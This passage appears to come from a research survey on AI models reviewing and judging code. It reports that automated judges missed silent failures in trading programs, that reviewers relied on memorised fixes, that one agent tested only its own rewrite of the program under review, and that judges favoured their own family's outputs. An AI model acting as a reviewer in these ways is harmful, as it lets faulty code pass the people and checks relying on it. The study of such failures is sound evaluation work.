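The agents' performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 pull requests from two private repositories at a large company than on the public projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and this difference accounts for about a fifth of the gap. The models may also have been trained on some of the public projects, but certainly not on the private code.

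When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a condition did not do what the comment beside it described. All the models approved it because the comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 took the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked other parts of the file against it.

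### A judge that accepted every silent failure

*MintEval* compares generated trading programs with reference programs. Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could find the silent failures by reading the code. They used the unmodified judge from *QuantCode-Bench*, which is given the trader's instruction and the generated code and decides whether they match. The judge ran on its default model, Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning turned off.

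| Program | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, close to the reference | 145 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, silent failure | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, close to the reference | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, silent failure | 120 | 0 |
| Code for a different strategy | 0 | 7 |

Both before and after the review, 27.5% of Opus 5.5's programs were silent failures. The judge did not accept everything, but in the seven cases it rejected, the researchers had paired an instruction with a program that used a different kind of signal to enter trades. That mismatch is easy to notice from a quick reading. To find a stop that wrongly follows the price down, the judge has to work out what the program does over several bars.

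Seven programs are a small control, and if unclear instructions caused some of Opus 5.5's 55 failures, the judge could reasonably accept that code.

### Why the results differ

Another experiment helps separate the possible reasons, because it gave a current model real mistakes to find and let it run the code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed their SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong according to Yu and colleagues' stronger tests and a later check of the labels. At high effort, a setting that makes the model do more work before answering, Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones.

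| Code under review | Source of the faults | Could the model run it? | Faults missed | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions, older models | planted | no | 8–12% | 42–61% |
| Short functions, newer models | planted | no | 1% | 4–6% |
| Pull requests, best agent | project history | yes | 28% | not measured |
| Django patches, Opus 5.5 | coding agents | yes | 45% | 6% |
| Trading programs, Sonnet 4 | models | no | 100% | 0% |

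Program size explains some of this. In *CRBugBench*, where a typical pull request added or removed 189 lines, agents were less likely to find a bug in a larger change. But the judge in *MintEval* found none of the faults in a trading program that is only a single function.

The type of fault probably matters more. Planted faults may stand out from the surrounding code, as they may have for Oertel and colleagues' participants, while a model's own mistakes need not. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested GPT-4 Turbo on both. It accepted half of the model-written Java functions that failed their tests. The researchers then planted faults in correct functions it had accepted, and it detected at least 88% of them. However, part of that success came from a general tendency to reject code. When the researchers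 rewrote the functions without changing what they did, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones.

Farrag's data support the same conclusion. The false acceptance rate of about 1% covers only the planted faults. It excludes 79 programs that passed the stronger tests and were counted as correct, but turned out to be defective. Six models reviewed each of these programs with the long prompt and rejected them in about 285 of 474 reviews, so they missed the faults roughly 40% of the time. The true miss rate is probably higher, because Farrag found most of the defects by following up rejections. Many of the defects were minor, and 29 of the programs failed only at the limits of what a number type can hold.

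The Django patches were hard for a similar reason, since every wrong patch had already passed one set of tests. About 17 in 100 patches that pass those tests fail a stronger set. Opus 5.5 would reject about nine of those 17 and accept the other eight, and it would also reject about five correct patches. The stronger tests' labels are open to dispute, however, because Opus 5.5 itself judged in a separate analysis that 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong had failed tests of behaviour that the issue did not ask for. Some of its acceptances may therefore have been correct.

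A newer judge than Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, would probably have done better on the trading programs. More reasoning would probably have helped too, since Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong Django patches at low effort but 45% at high effort. Stronger models also rejected correct code less often. Among programs whose labels were checked with stronger tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct ones with Farrag's long prompt, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. But until somebody repeats the *MintEval* test with a current model, we can't tell how much of the judge's failure was due to its age and how much to the difficulty of the faults.

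### What running the code adds

Some faults are hard to see when reading code but obvious when it runs. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that was supposed to make a Django search option reject any value other than `True` or `False`. The agent added the check `self.rhs not in (True, False)` and a test. The check looks right, but it lets the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`. Running the code with that value would reveal the fault immediately.

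Researchers gave six reviewer models, most of them older or smaller, the official test results for 122 runs of a coding agent. Five of the six caught more wrong patches and rejected fewer correct ones than they did with unchecked notes about the patch, and two made no mistakes. But the researchers had used the same tests to decide which patches were right, so a reviewer could get every answer right by trusting the results. The experiment shows that most of these models can use a reliable check when they have one.

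Without the official tests, Guo and colleagues had a model write new ones and kept only those that failed on the unpatched code. These tests, together with an automatic search for errors in the code, caught 76% of the wrong patches but also rejected 66% of the correct ones. Rejecting 70% of the patches at random would do almost as well. Most of the false rejections were cases that the automatic checks left undecided and a model then judged.

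In Farrag's replication, showing reviewers the results of running the examples in the written requirements made little difference. False rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points with the labels from the stronger tests, and by 0.4 points with the fully corrected labels, which could be chance. These examples cover only a few inputs.

Jin and Chen checked models' rejections by running the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs both versions and overturns the rejection if the two behave identically, or if the original passes the tests and the fix fails. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3%. In the replication, where the models made far fewer mistakes before filtering, the rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6% on the Python programs. Many of the remaining rejections were right, because when the original and the fix gave different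 answers to a valid input, the fix was usually the one that met the requirement.

A model that is allowed to run code may still not test the program it is reviewing. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent run code while reviewing 300 programs. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that. Such a test can show that the correction works, but not that the original was faulty. The agent accepted no faulty programs and rejected 18.2% of those counted as correct, though some of these may have been faulty.

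The agents in *CRBugBench* ran code in only about 8% of their steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching. Running the code sometimes revealed errors. While reviewing a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on some of them and found that it worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested.

Shen and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 often relied on its memory of the official fix. Given only the text of the issues, it could reproduce 67% of the lines changed in the fixes, not counting lines the issues already contained. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where memory seemed to play a part, compared with 46% in the others. The wrong patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge, so this does not prove that relying on memory caused the additional errors.

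Running a trading program is not enough to reveal a silent failure, because the chart still looks normal. The reviewer also needs to know what the program should have done. To check this, the reviewer could write a short series of prices for which the instruction gives an obvious answer, such as a fall from 100 to 97.5 when the rule is to sell at a 2% loss. The judge in *MintEval* had no way to run such a test.

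### Models reviewing their own family's code

A model might overlook its own mistakes because it would make them again. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 competition problems. One model wrote a program, then the same model or the other one reviewed it without running it and returned a final version. The table gives the share of final programs that passed their tests.

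| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed programs, and Claude repaired 26 of them. Claude's programs had only 10 failures, and each reviewer repaired three. However, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs, while Claude broke three of them. The strength of the reviewer therefore seems to matter more than whether it comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code.

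The experiment did not include a second attempt made without seeing the first program, so some of the repairs may come from solving the problem again rather than from reviewing the code. Competition problems also state their requirements precisely. When a model misreads a vague request, a second copy may well misread it the same way, as GPT-5's repeated failures on SWE-bench suggest.

*Broken by Default* (2026) found that models can recognise security flaws in code they have written. Researchers returned 89 programs with proven security flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the programs (78.7%) as vulnerable. The models knew from the request what kind of fault to look for, and because every program was vulnerable, the test could not measure false alarms.

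Models that judge output can also favour their own, which is a separate problem from missing errors. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own writing higher than its quality justified, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. That study covered model output in general. For code, Crupi and colleagues found almost no such preference among eight older models. The *MintEval* judge accepted every silent failure from both Claude and GPT, so its results could hardly have shown a preference.

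Crupi and colleagues also report that judges overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people. This is partly a result of their method. They removed every human-written function that failed its tests, so judges could underrate human code but not overrate it, while they could do either with the models' code. Even among correct Java functions, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of those written by people, compared with 28% overall. But models are more likely to succeed on easy problems, so their correct solutions may have been easier to judge.

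When a model chooses between two pieces of code, its choice also depends on which comes first. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that this effect is strong in both general-purpose models and models trained as judges. A team that generates several patches and has a model pick the best should therefore ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. The effect does not arise when a model reviews a single patch.
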